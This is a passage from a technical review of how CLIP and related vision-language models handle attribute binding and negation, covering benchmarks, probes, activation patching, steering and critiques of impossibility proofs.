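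The unnatural questions are useful for research because they differ from ordinary ones by a single word, which makes the effect of that word easy to isolate. But the figure of 37 to 71 per cent is probably too high as a measure of how often models misunderstand people. A better measure would use questions in which the negation has a purpose, such as which of four listed cities is not a capital. The answer "Madrid" could not then be read as a sensible correction of the user's mistake.

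## Bag-of-words behaviour and what it hides

Llama's shortcut heads promote "frog" because the prompt contains "amphibian", regardless of what the prompt says about amphibians. A model that handled its whole input this way would show bag-of-words behaviour, treating the input as an unordered set of concepts and ignoring which word applies to which. It would lack binding, the linking of an attribute, relation or negation to the right object.

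### A sum of word vectors

The simplest bag-of-words model gives each word $w$ a fixed vector $v_w$ and represents a caption by the sum of its word vectors:

$$t(\text{a dog and no cat}) = v_{\text{a}} + v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{no}} + v_{\text{cat}} = t(\text{a cat and no dog}).$$

Adding the terms in a different order gives the same sum, so the two captions get the same vector. Any later computation on that vector must give the same result for both, so the photograph of the dog would match them equally well.

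A probe can still detect the negation. If $v_{\text{no}}$ is not a linear combination of the other word vectors, there is a direction $p$ with $p \cdot v_{\text{no}} = 1$ and $p \cdot v_w = 0$ for every other word, so $p \cdot t$ equals the number of times "no" occurs. This probe would detect captions with a negation with 100 per cent accuracy, but no probe could do better than chance at identifying which animal the negation excludes. A probe's success at detecting negation is therefore not evidence that the model represents what the negation applies to.

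*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) turns this argument into a test. A classifier receives a sentence vector and a verb, and has to decide whether "not" applies to that verb. Every sentence has two verbs and one negation, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The adverbs keep the classifier from just looking for the verb next to "not". Ettinger and colleagues also run the test on averaged word vectors, which must score at chance to show that the words alone don't give away the answer. This check matters because averaged word vectors reached 70 per cent on a question about word order in an earlier study, presumably because some orders are more common than others. Captions would have the same problem if people wrote "no cat" more often than "no dog".

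### How the claim arose, and why training rewards the shortcut

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) made the behaviour widely known in models that match images with text. Its benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 cases. In each, the model must choose between the true caption and a rearranged one, such as "the grass is eating the horse" instead of "the horse is eating the grass". CLIP chose correctly in 62 per cent of the attribute cases, where guessing gives 50 per cent. BLIP and X-VLM reached 88 and 87 per cent, but most models were near or below chance on relations.

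Even CLIP's 62 per cent may overstate its ability, because a reader can reject the caption about grass eating an animal without seeing the image. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some benchmarks of this kind can be solved by comparing the captions and ignoring the image.

The standard tests, which measure how well a model finds the right caption for an image among thousands, did not reveal the problem. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in all the captions of two such test sets, most models lost little accuracy, because knowing which things are in a photograph is usually enough to match it to its caption.

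CLIP's training has the same weakness. It uses batches of image–caption pairs, and for image $i$ it minimises

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(i, t_j)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, $t_i$ the image's own caption and $\tau$ a scaling constant. In a batch drawn at random from the web, there is probably no second caption about a dog on grass, so an encoder that ignores word order can do about as well as one that doesn't. Now suppose that the batch also contains "a cat and no dog" as a wrong caption for the photograph. A bag-of-words encoder must give it the same score as "a dog and no cat", so the fraction can't exceed one half and the loss can't fall below $\log 2$. The encoder can improve only by registering the order.

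Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore fine-tuned CLIP on batches with such "hard negatives", both rearranged captions and very similar images, and its scores for attributes and relations improved. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that contrastive training can also improve attribute binding without them.

### What each of CLIP's vectors contains

A wrong match could come from the image vector, the text vector or the comparison between them. Koishigarina and colleagues tested these possibilities separately, using three datasets of pictures with two objects each. CLEVR has coloured geometric shapes. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals, but each colour or texture always appears on the same side, which could inflate a probe's accuracy. PUG:SPARE removes that regularity. The first column of figures below gives CLIP's accuracy at choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours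 swapped. The next two give the accuracy of linear probes that read a given object's colour from one vector alone. The last gives accuracy on the caption test after a correction described later.

| Dataset | Caption choice | Image probe | Text probe | Caption choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

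CLIP performs close to chance when matching an image to a caption depends on which colour goes with which object, even though the image vector and the caption vector each encode that information. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP behaves like a bag of words only when it compares images with text.

They also trained classifiers on the image vectors to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The same colours and shapes are present with or without the red sphere, yet the classifiers still exceeded 80 per cent in scenes of up to 35 objects. This is good evidence against an unordered set of colours and shapes, but not quite against a bag that also counts them, because the number of spheres equals the number of green objects unless the red sphere is there to add one more.

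Koishigarina and colleagues used the control mentioned earlier as a baseline for the probe scores. Its encoders were trained from random weights to register only which colours were present, and probes on them scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The researchers took the gap between these scores and CLIP's as confirmation that a bag of words lacks the structure needed for binding.

For text, the control rather weakens their case. Both objects have the same colour in one CLEVR scene out of eight. A probe that knew only which colours were present would get those scenes right and guess between two colours in the rest, for a score of

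$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.56.$$

A score of 0.85 means that the supposed bag of words must contain a good deal of information about binding. CLIP's training did not reward binding, but it did not remove it either. Even an untrained transformer combines the words of a caption in a way that depends on their order, and traces of that order probably survive in the final vector. The near-perfect results of the text probes may therefore come more from the architecture than from anything CLIP learned about colours and shapes.

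The same may be true of images. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) reports probing accuracies of 0.82 on captions and 0.90 on pictures of animals for a baseline labelled "random", which is probably an untrained encoder. CLIP scores 0.99 and 0.98.

### A linear map that recovers the binding

Koishigarina and colleagues have better evidence than the probes. They left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vectors by a matrix $A$ before the comparison:

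$$s(x, t) = \langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\, A f_{\text{text}}(t) \rangle.$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and learns from correct captions with swapped ones as hard negatives. This method, LABCLIP, produced the last column of the table. If CLIP had given the correct and swapped captions the same vector, any matrix would have mapped both to the same output. The image vector must contain the binding too, because only the image determines which caption is right.

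On photographs, a version trained on COCO, a standard set of captioned pictures, raised CLIP's ARO score from 0.63 to 0.82 for relations, but only from 0.63 to 0.69 for attributes. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming single objects on ImageNet from 0.56 to 0.46.

A variant trained without swapped captions supports the explanation of why CLIP takes the shortcut. On CLEVR, this variant did as well as the one trained with them, but on COCO its ARO score for relations ended at 0.59, slightly below where it started. CLEVR has so few colours and shapes that an ordinary batch will often include a swapped caption by chance, which almost never happens with COCO.

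LABCLIP almost always failed when tested on pairings of colour and shape that it had not seen in training. The test scenes in the table were new combinations of two objects, but every pairing in them, such as "brown cube", had appeared in training. When the researchers used a dataset with some pairings held out, accuracy was 1.29 per cent. After they reshuffled the same data so that every pairing appeared in training, accuracy was 94.3 per cent. The matrix seems to have learned to translate each pairing separately.

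Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum with one term per object:

$$f(\text{red cube, blue sphere}) \approx u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}}.$$

Sums of this kind account for about 90 per cent of the variance in the text vectors, and for 75 to 84 per cent in the image vectors on PUG:SPARE. So CLIP's vectors look more like a bag of objects than a bag of words. If $u_{\text{red cube}}$ were just $u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}$, swapping the colours would again leave the total unchanged, so the binding must be in the part of $u_{\text{red cube}}$ that this sum leaves out. In CLIP, a small network can't learn to predict this part from the colour and the shape. Uselis and colleagues think this is why it doesn't match between the image and text encoders.

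Koishigarina and colleagues also trained dual encoders from scratch on scenes with many combinations. These encoders learned a simple rule, based on multiplying concepts instead of adding them, that worked for unseen pairings. So using a single vector per input does not by itself rule out binding. For the caption "a dog and no cat", the text encoder would need a vector for "no cat" that is more than "no" plus "cat", and the image encoder would need a matching representation. The study did not test negation.

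### Crowded scenes

Two objects make an easy scene. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, used pictures with 18 coloured shapes and measured how much a representation $Z$ reveals about the objects $O$ once the list of colours and shapes $F$ is known:

$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z).$$

$O$ records whether the picture contains each possible combination of colour and shape. A picture can contain blue things and squares without containing a blue square, so representing the absence of a blue square in such a picture requires binding colour to shape.

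In DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, a linear probe on the summary vector recovered 0.8 per cent of this information. A neural network recovered 42.4 per cent from the same vector, and a probe with access to the separate vectors for each image patch recovered 94.1 per cent. The patch vectors held nearly all the binding information, but when the model compressed the image into one vector, it lost more than half of it or stored it in a form the probes could not read. In a similar comparison using a summary vector plus the average of the patch vectors, CLIP scored 47.7 per cent and DINOv2 41.8 per cent. The claim that CLIP has binding information is therefore supported only for simple scenes.

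### Whether the similarity score is to blame

In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) attribute bag-of-words behaviour mainly to comparing one vector per image with one vector per caption. Each item in their benchmark, BISCOR-CTRL, has two computer-generated scenes and two captions that differ only in binding. A model succeeds if both correct pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would succeed 16.7 per cent of the time, but the five models tested, including CLIP, succeeded on only 1.4 to 8.5 per cent of items. They fell below chance because a model that hardly registers binding tends to score the same caption higher for both images, which guarantees a failure.

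Miranda and colleagues then cut each image into overlapping crops and each caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", plus the full caption. The frozen encoders turned every crop and phrase into a vector. The new score finds the best crop for each of the $M$ phrases and averages the similarities:

$$S = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i \cos(v_i, l_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of a crop and $l_j$ that of a phrase. Success rates rose to between 24.9 and 56.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from colours. CLIP reached 76.5 per cent on swapped colours but only 4.7 on swapped sizes and 2.5 on quantities.

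The experiment shows that the encoders recognise a black cat when given a crop of the cat and the phrase "black cat". This does not establish that CLIP's vector for the whole scene contains the binding, because the cropping and parsing do most of the binding beforehand. Splitting the caption is also not always enough, since *ABE-CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP may still fail to match an attribute to its object when a phrase contains only those two.

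In a second experiment, which used no handmade crops or phrases, Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer on COCO to compare CLIP's patch vectors with its word vectors, again without changing the encoders. CLIP's score on BISCOR-CTRL rose from 1.4 to 15.1 per cent, and the score of a newer model, Perception Encoder, rose from 8.5 to 30.0. The same transformer did not help when it received only the two summary vectors, and fine-tuning all of CLIP on COCO left its score at 1.4. However, 15.1 per cent is still just below what random scores would give, so for CLIP the result is more a partial repair than proof of a hidden ability.

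Miranda's transformer failed on the summary vectors, although LABCLIP had recovered binding from them with a single matrix. But LABCLIP was trained on the colour–shape pairings in its test, while Miranda's transformer was trained on photographs and tested on computer-generated shapes. Both results are expected if CLIP stores each pairing differently, as Uselis and colleagues argue. The summary vectors contain some binding, but in a form that does not carry over to new material, and using the score better can't fix that.

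A model that compares individual words with image patches, instead of whole captions with whole images, can still treat a caption as a bag of words. Suppose a picture of a black dog and a white cat is captioned "a white dog and a black cat". If each word is matched separately to its best patch, "white" matches the cat and "dog" matches the dog, so every word has a good match even though the caption swaps the colours. *BindCLIP* (2026) addresses this by making words and regions compete for each other, and reports its largest improvements on relations.

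Another option is to process the image and text together from the start, as ViLT does. Pearson and colleagues compared ViLT with CLIP on pairings absent from their fine-tuning data. Each model chose from five labels, two of which had swapped attributes. Before fine-tuning, ViLT chose correctly 29 per cent of the time and CLIP 34 per cent. After fine-tuning, ViLT scored 83 per cent and CLIP 23 per cent. Joint processing therefore made binding easier to learn but did not produce it without fine-tuning. Both models still had trouble with "left" and "right".

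### Text-only language models

Word order matters more when a language model is trained to predict the next word, because "the dog chased the" and "the cat chased the" have different likely continuations. Consistent with this, *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reports that irregular word order makes a language harder for such models to learn.

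Models can nevertheless do a surprising amount with a bag of words. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models worked solutions to competition mathematics problems with all the words shuffled, and the models still answered correctly 62 to 90 per cent of the time. When random words replaced the originals, they were right less than 3 per cent of the time. The shuffled solutions still contained their numbers, though, and the right one may have stood out because it was repeated. The result shows that this task needs little word order, but the models may still be able to use it.

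Other tests find that models do use word order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) measures how often models can restore a scrambled expression. For expressions they could explain well unscrambled, models succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time when no neighbouring parts stayed together, and 40.2 per cent when two neighbouring pairs did. A pure bag-of-words model would do equally well in both cases.

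Sentence embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, are the closest textual counterpart to CLIP, and people often describe them as blind to negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces much of this reputation to an unfair comparison. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or changing a word, so in the study's data the reversed sentence shared about 72 per cent of its vocabulary with the original, while a faithful paraphrase shared about 6 per cent. The reversal moved the vector less than the paraphrase did in all 180 comparisons. When the researchers matched the overlap in wording, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings do register a reversal, but a change of vocabulary can easily have a larger effect, and real inputs usually resemble the unmatched pairs.

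*Legible Failures* (2026) provides the most direct test of binding in language models. Each prompt assigns obligations to several entities and then asks about one of them. The study kept the assignments fixed, changed only the entity in the question, and checked whether a probe's reading changed to the matching obligation. With $K$ entities, a probe that detected only which obligations the prompt mentioned would be right $1/K$ of the time. The probes beat this baseline in 15 of 16 models, all but the small Pythia-410M, and the average margin across all 16 was 0.37. The correct binding was readable even when the model answered wrongly, much as CLIP's vectors can contain a binding that its score does not reflect.

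The same design would work for negation. A prompt could state that there is a dog and no cat, and the question could be about either animal.

### Generative vision-language models

There is causal evidence for binding in models that write answers about images, but not in CLIP. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. To continue the caption, the model had to identify the object not yet mentioned. The model's activations at the last word reflected that object's position in the middle layers, and its colour and shape in later layers. The model seems to use location as a label that holds an object's features together.

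Assouel and colleagues tested this in a simpler task. They asked the model for the colour of a particular shape and swapped its internal position signals for two objects, which a bag-of-words representation would not contain. Swapping these signals in the layers that retrieve features made the model name the other object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

The mechanism weakens when objects resemble each other. With nine objects, accuracy was 0.99 when their colours and shapes were distinct and 0.89 when objects shared them. With sixteen, it fell from 0.79 to 0.59. Replacing the weakened position signal with an average one from the easier pictures recovered about half of the lost accuracy in both cases, so poor position signals cause a large part of these errors.

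An accuracy figure can't show whether a wrong answer is a binding error. If a model calls a black dog white, it may have taken the colour from the cat beside it or made it up. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an error as misbinding only if the wrong attribute or position belongs to another object of the same kind in the picture. Binding errors seem to be fixable in generative models. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) fine-tuned models to deal with one object at a time by giving each object's coordinates, and the binding errors disappeared.

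## Negation in image–text embeddings

CLIP's vectors can encode which colour belongs to which object even when its similarity score doesn't reflect this. Negation adds a difficulty. A text encoder can point the vector for "a black dog" towards pictures of black dogs, but pictures without a cat may have nothing else in common. When a caption says "no cat", the encoder has to produce a vector that is closer to pictures without cats than to pictures with them, even though the caption names a cat.

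### Scores far below chance

The main test is NegBench, which Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has about 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In the retrieval task, a model ranks images for a query that names both something present and something absent, such as "a beach with no people". In the multiple-choice task, it picks one of four captions for an image by cosine similarity. The correct caption affirms an object that is present, negates one that is absent, or does both. The other captions are wrong about at least one object. The absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, so the negations are plausible.

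On VOC2007, a standard set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the right caption was affirmative and 3 per cent when it was negated. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so CLIP must have been systematically choosing a wrong caption. A model that ignores "not" scores each caption by the objects it mentions. If the options for a photograph of a dog include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog", such a model scores the second caption higher because it mentions the dog, even though the first is correct. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models they tested often chose captions denying an object that was in the picture, a pattern they call affirmation bias.

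Larger versions of CLIP did no better overall, and neither did the newer dual encoders SigLIP and AIMV2. Two medical models were also 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points less accurate at choosing between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity" than on a control task with only affirmative captions.

Negation appears to hurt retrieval less. On COCO, CLIP ranked the labelled image in its top five for 54.8 per cent of ordinary queries and 48.0 per cent of negated ones. But this measure counts only one image as correct, and many COCO images would fit a query for an empty kitchen with no person in sight. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* therefore used a generative vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge. The judge first checked whether the retrieved image matched the rest of the query, then whether it contained the excluded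 object.

CLIP's top image showed a suitable scene for 47.2 per cent of NegBench queries, and showed a suitable scene without the excluded object for 40.3 per cent. The excluded object was therefore absent in 85 per cent of the cases where CLIP found a suitable scene. For three fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the figure is 86 to 88 per cent. Most pictures lack most objects, so a model can satisfy many of these queries without processing the negation. The differences between the models mainly reflect how well they find the rest of the scene, so the multiple-choice task is the better test of negation.

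### Separating "no dog" from "dog" but not from "no cat"

CLIP learned from web captions, which rarely mention what a picture lacks. An obvious remedy is to train it on captions that do, but this can go wrong, as it did with ConCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions built from a single template.

Alhamoud and colleagues put object names into 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentence patterns and plotted the text vectors in two dimensions. CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negated captions overlapped. ConCLIP separated the two kinds clearly, but it placed all the negated captions near a single point, whatever object they excluded. A text-only sentence model separated captions by object along one axis and by negation along another.

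ConCLIP is therefore a real example of a model that detects "no" and little else. A probe could easily find negation in its text vectors but almost nothing about the excluded object. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, but ConCLIP's search results suggest that little was hidden. For the query "a kitchen with no fridge", it returned pictures of a toilet. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, ConCLIP's top image satisfied the judge on 30.7 per cent of 900 short negated queries, against 44.9 per cent for the original CLIP.

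More varied captions work better. Alhamoud and colleagues used an object detector to check that certain objects were absent from images, then used a language model to write captions mentioning those absent objects, for about 10 million images in all. Fine-tuning on these captions raised CLIP's top-five retrieval on negated queries from 48.0 to 57.8 per cent. However, fine-tuning on the same images with their original captions raised it to 54.5 per cent, so the negations account for only about a third of the gain.

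Negated captions mattered more in the multiple-choice task. Training on the original captions lowered accuracy on COCO from 39.2 to 34.7 per cent, while training on the negated ones raised it to 47.3 per cent. Adding training questions with one right and three wrong captions raised it further, to 54.4 per cent, although these questions closely resemble the test.

### How "no" travels through the text encoder

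Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, looked for the parts of CLIP's text encoder that handle negation. They used 490 images, each with a correct and an incorrect caption that differed by only one word, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose the correct caption 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

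They then used activation patching, copying one activation at a time from the negated caption into a run on the affirmative one. If $S_c$ is the image's similarity to the correct caption, $S_f$ its similarity to the incorrect, negated one, and $S_c^*$ the similarity after the replacement, the effect is

$$\mathrm{CTE} = \frac{S_c - S_c^*}{S_c - S_f}.$$

A value of 1 means this single activation lowers the score as much as the word "no" does. When the negated caption is correct, the two captions swap roles.

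The captions differ only at "no", and CLIP reads its text vector from the last token, so the effect has to start at "no" and end at the last token. In layers 0 to 3, nearly all the effect was at the position of "no". At layer 4 it dropped sharply there and moved to the last two tokens, the full stop and the marker that ends the text. From layer 8 onwards it was concentrated at the end marker. The attention head that attended most selectively to "no" was also in layer 4, and it carried information from "no" to the full stop.

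When the negated caption was correct, the noun's first token also had a clear effect in the middle layers, where one would look for a step that combines "no" with "giraffes". Quantmeyer and colleagues offer an explanation for this but call it speculative.

CLIP's attention to "no" was about the same whether it chose the right caption or the wrong one. None of the heads that attended selectively to "no" had a correlation above 0.2 with the difference between the two captions' scores. CLIP therefore seems to pass on information about the word even when this does not change the scores enough for it to choose the right caption. Some of the errors may come from how CLIP processes the image. When the object was in the picture, CLIP was more accurate if the object was large, reaching 85 per cent for objects that filled at least a tenth of the image.

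The path was traced only in the 153 cases that CLIP got right by a clear margin, because the method measures how much of an effect a patch restores and so needs an effect to restore. Each caption names only one kind of thing, so the experiment can show where the information about "no" goes, but not whether CLIP would attach it to the right noun if there were two.

### A direction for negation, and what a probe for it proves

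*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* also reports that negation is detectable at layer 4. The researchers had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording, then trained a linear probe on the activations at the end marker. In all three versions of CLIP tested, the layer-4 probe distinguished the original captions from the negated ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

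The weights $W$ of such a probe define a direction, and the researchers pushed the activation $h$ along it:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}.$$

They did this at every layer, using that layer's own probe and $\alpha = 0.13$. Multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ keeps the added part proportional to the size of the activation.

On the 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", steering raised the share of top images that passed both of the judge's questions from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent. CLIP fine-tuned on millions of NegBench-style captions reached 53.1 per cent. Steering also produced gains of 7.7 and 7.1 points when scored by two smaller judges, but the fine-tuned model did slightly better on both. The gain from steering may be slightly overstated, since the strength used, 0.13, was the best of several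 tried. On ten queries for unusual pictures, such as a book that is not made of paper, steering raised the number of correct top results from six to eight.

The probe shows only that the activation at the end marker carries information about whether the caption is negated, and a probe can detect "no" even in a plain sum of word vectors. The probe's labels also ignore what each caption excludes, so a probe could score 99 per cent on ConCLIP even though that model puts "no dog" and "no cat" in nearly the same place. Using more than 4,000 captions would not fix this, because the training set would need pairs such as "a dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog", labelled with the excluded animal.

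Steering provides causal evidence, but the direction is the same for every query. Suppose the researchers had added a fixed vector $c$ only to the final text vector $t$. Leaving aside the rescaling of the text vector, an image with vector $i$ would then score

$$(t + c)\cdot i = t \cdot i + c \cdot i,$$

and the bonus $c \cdot i$ would not depend on what the query excludes. If the bonus happened to favour emptier pictures, CLIP would return fewer cashiers, but also fewer of everything else. Because the actual method changes earlier layers too, later ones could combine the direction with the excluded noun. A comparison of "a dog and no cat" with "a cat and no dog" on the same images would reveal whether they do. The study did not run this comparison, and it did not compare its direction with random ones.

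### Whether a single vector could ever be enough

Two papers argue for versions of the claim that no amount of training would solve the problem with negation, because it lies in comparing one image vector with one text vector.

Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, asks whether a model like CLIP could be perfectly logical. The argument has two main premises:

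- The model gives each image and each description one vector and compares them by cosine similarity.
- Every description that is true of an image must score exactly 1 with it, and every description that is false of it must score exactly −1.

The only direction that has a cosine of −1 with an image vector $i$ is $-i$. So every false description of the dog photograph must share this one vector, including "there is a cat" and "there is a piano". "There is a cat" is also false of a photograph of a bird, so both image vectors must be opposite to the vector for that description, which makes them identical. But "there is a dog" is true of one photograph and false of the other, so it would have to have a cosine of both 1 and −1 with the same vector. Brody's proof is longer and uses descriptions joined by "or", but it reaches the same contradiction.

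The argument is valid, but its second premise is too strong. A model only has to score true captions above false ones to choose the right caption. Brody calls the result a limiting case and leaves open what happens if scores only have to be close to 1 and −1.

The contradiction still holds under somewhat looser conditions. Suppose true descriptions lie within an angle $\delta$ of the image and false ones within $\delta$ of its opposite. Both photographs then lie within $\delta$ of the vector opposite to "cat", so they are at most $2\delta$ apart. "There is a dog" lies within $\delta$ of the first photograph, and so within $3\delta$ of the second. But it must also be at least $180° - \delta$ from the second, which is possible only if $\delta \geq 45°$. This example therefore rules out any model in which true descriptions must score above about 0.71 and false ones below −0.71, but not a model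 that only has to rank captions correctly.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ask for less and claim more. They argue that no space of this kind can represent the basic content of images and also represent negation. They make the same claim about attribute binding and spatial relations. If $i_x$ and $t_x$ are the image and text vectors of a concept $x$, and $t_{\neg x}$ is the text vector of "no $x$", their three conditions for negation are:

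$$
\begin{aligned}
(4.1)\quad & t_{\neg x}\cdot t_x < t_{\neg x}\cdot t_y\\
(4.2)\quad & i_x\cdot t_{\neg x} < i_x\cdot t_y\\
(4.3)\quad & t_x\cdot t_y < t_{\neg x}\cdot t_{\neg y}
\end{aligned}
$$

Under 4.1, "no dog" must be further from "dog" than from "car". Under 4.2, a photograph of a dog must score lower with "no dog" than with "car". Under 4.3, "no dog" and "no car" must be more similar to each other than "dog" and "car" are, because many pictures fit both negated captions.

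A good model may not need to meet these conditions. Image search and caption choice compare images with texts, so the distance between two texts is not part of the score. One reason to want "no dog" close to "dog" is that both are about dogs. Condition 4.2 concerns the order of two captions that are both false of the photograph, so getting that order wrong need not cause any error. The model does need to score "no dog" above "dog" when there is no dog in the picture, and below it when there is.

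The argument that the conditions cannot be met begins with what might be called the superposition lemma. An image of two things should be similar to images of each and less similar to images of anything else. Kang and colleagues express this as a maximisation over unit vectors $v$:

$$i_{xy} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\Big[v\cdot i_x + v\cdot i_y - \sum_{z\neq x,y} v\cdot i_z\Big].$$

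If the vectors for all concepts add up to about zero, the solution is the sum $i_x + i_y$, rescaled to length 1. The paper treats negation the same way. "No $x$" should be similar to every other concept and dissimilar to $x$, and the vector that best meets both requirements is $t_{\neg x} = -i_x$. But if negation reverses every vector, "no dog" and "no car" are exactly as similar as "dog" and "car", which violates 4.3.

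The maximisation is the weak step in the proof. The conditions are inequalities, so a region of vectors can satisfy them. The proof selects one vector by a further criterion and shows that it fails, but does not rule out the others.

It is easy to construct vectors that do meet the conditions. Give each concept its own axis $e_x$, at right angles to all the others, and add one axis $u$ that all images share:

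$$t_x = e_x, \qquad i_x = 0.8\,e_x + 0.6\,u, \qquad t_{\neg x} = 0.6\,u - 0.8\,e_x.$$

All these vectors have length 1. The two sides of condition 4.1 are −0.8 and 0, those of 4.2 are −0.28 and 0, and those of 4.3 are 0 and 0.36, so all three conditions hold. A photograph of a dog scores 0.8 with "dog", 0.36 with "no cat", 0 with "cat" and −0.28 with "no dog", so both true captions score higher than both false ones.

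The same vectors can also tie the negation to a particular concept. If the vector for "a dog and no cat" is the sum of those for "dog" and "no cat", rescaled to length 1, it scores 0.82 with the dog photograph, while "a cat and no dog" scores −0.20. The shared axis acts like the constant input to the absence unit described at the start, and the excluded concept cancels it.

A single vector can therefore represent negation in simple scenes. Crowded scenes are harder because the image vector has a fixed length, so each additional object leaves less of it for the others. With the numbers above and equal shares for all objects, "no dog" scores as high as "dog" once the picture contains 16 objects. CLIP itself has trouble with fewer objects. Kang and colleagues found that beyond about six to eight, a photograph was no more similar to the names of its objects than random noise was. This is good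 evidence that CLIP's capacity is limited, but it doesn't prove that a single vector can't represent negation in crowded scenes.

Their argument about binding has the same gap. It implies that two scenes with swapped attributes must receive identical vectors, so no new projection or scoring rule could tell them apart. But LABCLIP, the linear map described in the previous section, recovered the binding from CLIP's own vectors, which would be impossible if they were identical. This shows that CLIP need not be at the optimum that the proofs assume. The result does not settle the matter for negation, which LABCLIP was not designed to handle, and the map failed on unseen pairings.

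Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, and separately trained a small network to score its image and text vectors. Both models stayed near chance on spatial relations. Their theory predicts this result, but we would also expect it if spatial relations were merely hard to learn from a small dataset.

### Moving the caption away from the excluded object

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, also start by claiming that no single vector can represent "not a cat", because the phrase leaves so many alternatives open. Their proof omits the case where the score dividing cat pictures from the rest is negative. If pictures of different things have vectors at right angles, the vector opposite to "cat" gives cat pictures a score of −1 and all others 0, which separates them.

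They propose to treat a negated caption as a region instead. A language model first splits "a dog but not a cat" into "a dog" and "a cat", and CLIP encodes each as an ordinary caption. Call the two vectors $e_a$ and $e_n$, and the angle between them $\theta$. The method draws a circular cap around each on the sphere of unit vectors, with angular radius $\alpha = \arccos t$. The threshold $t$ is a cosine similarity that works best between 0.90 and 0.95. The region for the whole caption is the part of the first cap that lies outside the second. When the caps overlap, its centre is

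$$d = \frac{\sin(\alpha + \theta/2)\,e_a - \sin(\alpha - \theta/2)\,e_n}{\sin\theta}.$$

The printed equation has a plus sign in the middle, but the pseudocode has the minus sign that the geometry requires. The resulting vector, $d$, is the embedding of "a dog" shifted slightly further from that of "a cat". The final score is the cosine similarity between the image and $d$, so in practice the method uses a single vector.

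It works far better than fine-tuning on the questions with a negated answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions by type of correct caption. The third row is the CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on both of their synthetic caption sets, about 70 million captions in all.

| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Both | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.0 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
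| ConCLIP | 15.6 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on synthetic captions | 73.1 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| CLIP with SpaceVLM | 77.4 | 71.8 | 50.0 | 66.3 |

The fine-tuned model still performs slightly better on captions that include one object and exclude another, like "a dog and no cat". SpaceVLM also improved GALIP, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. The share of GALIP's pictures that included what the prompt asked for and left out what the prompt excluded rose from 27.3 to 59.7 per cent.

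The language model, fine-tuned for this task on small parts of NegBench, identifies which object the caption negates, so CLIP only has to encode "a dog" and "a cat" separately. The result shows that CLIP's space contains good positions for negated captions, but it doesn't suggest that CLIP understands them. The text encoder fails to put the captions in those positions, which suggests that the problem is what it learned rather than the geometry of cosine similarity.

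### Comparing words with patches

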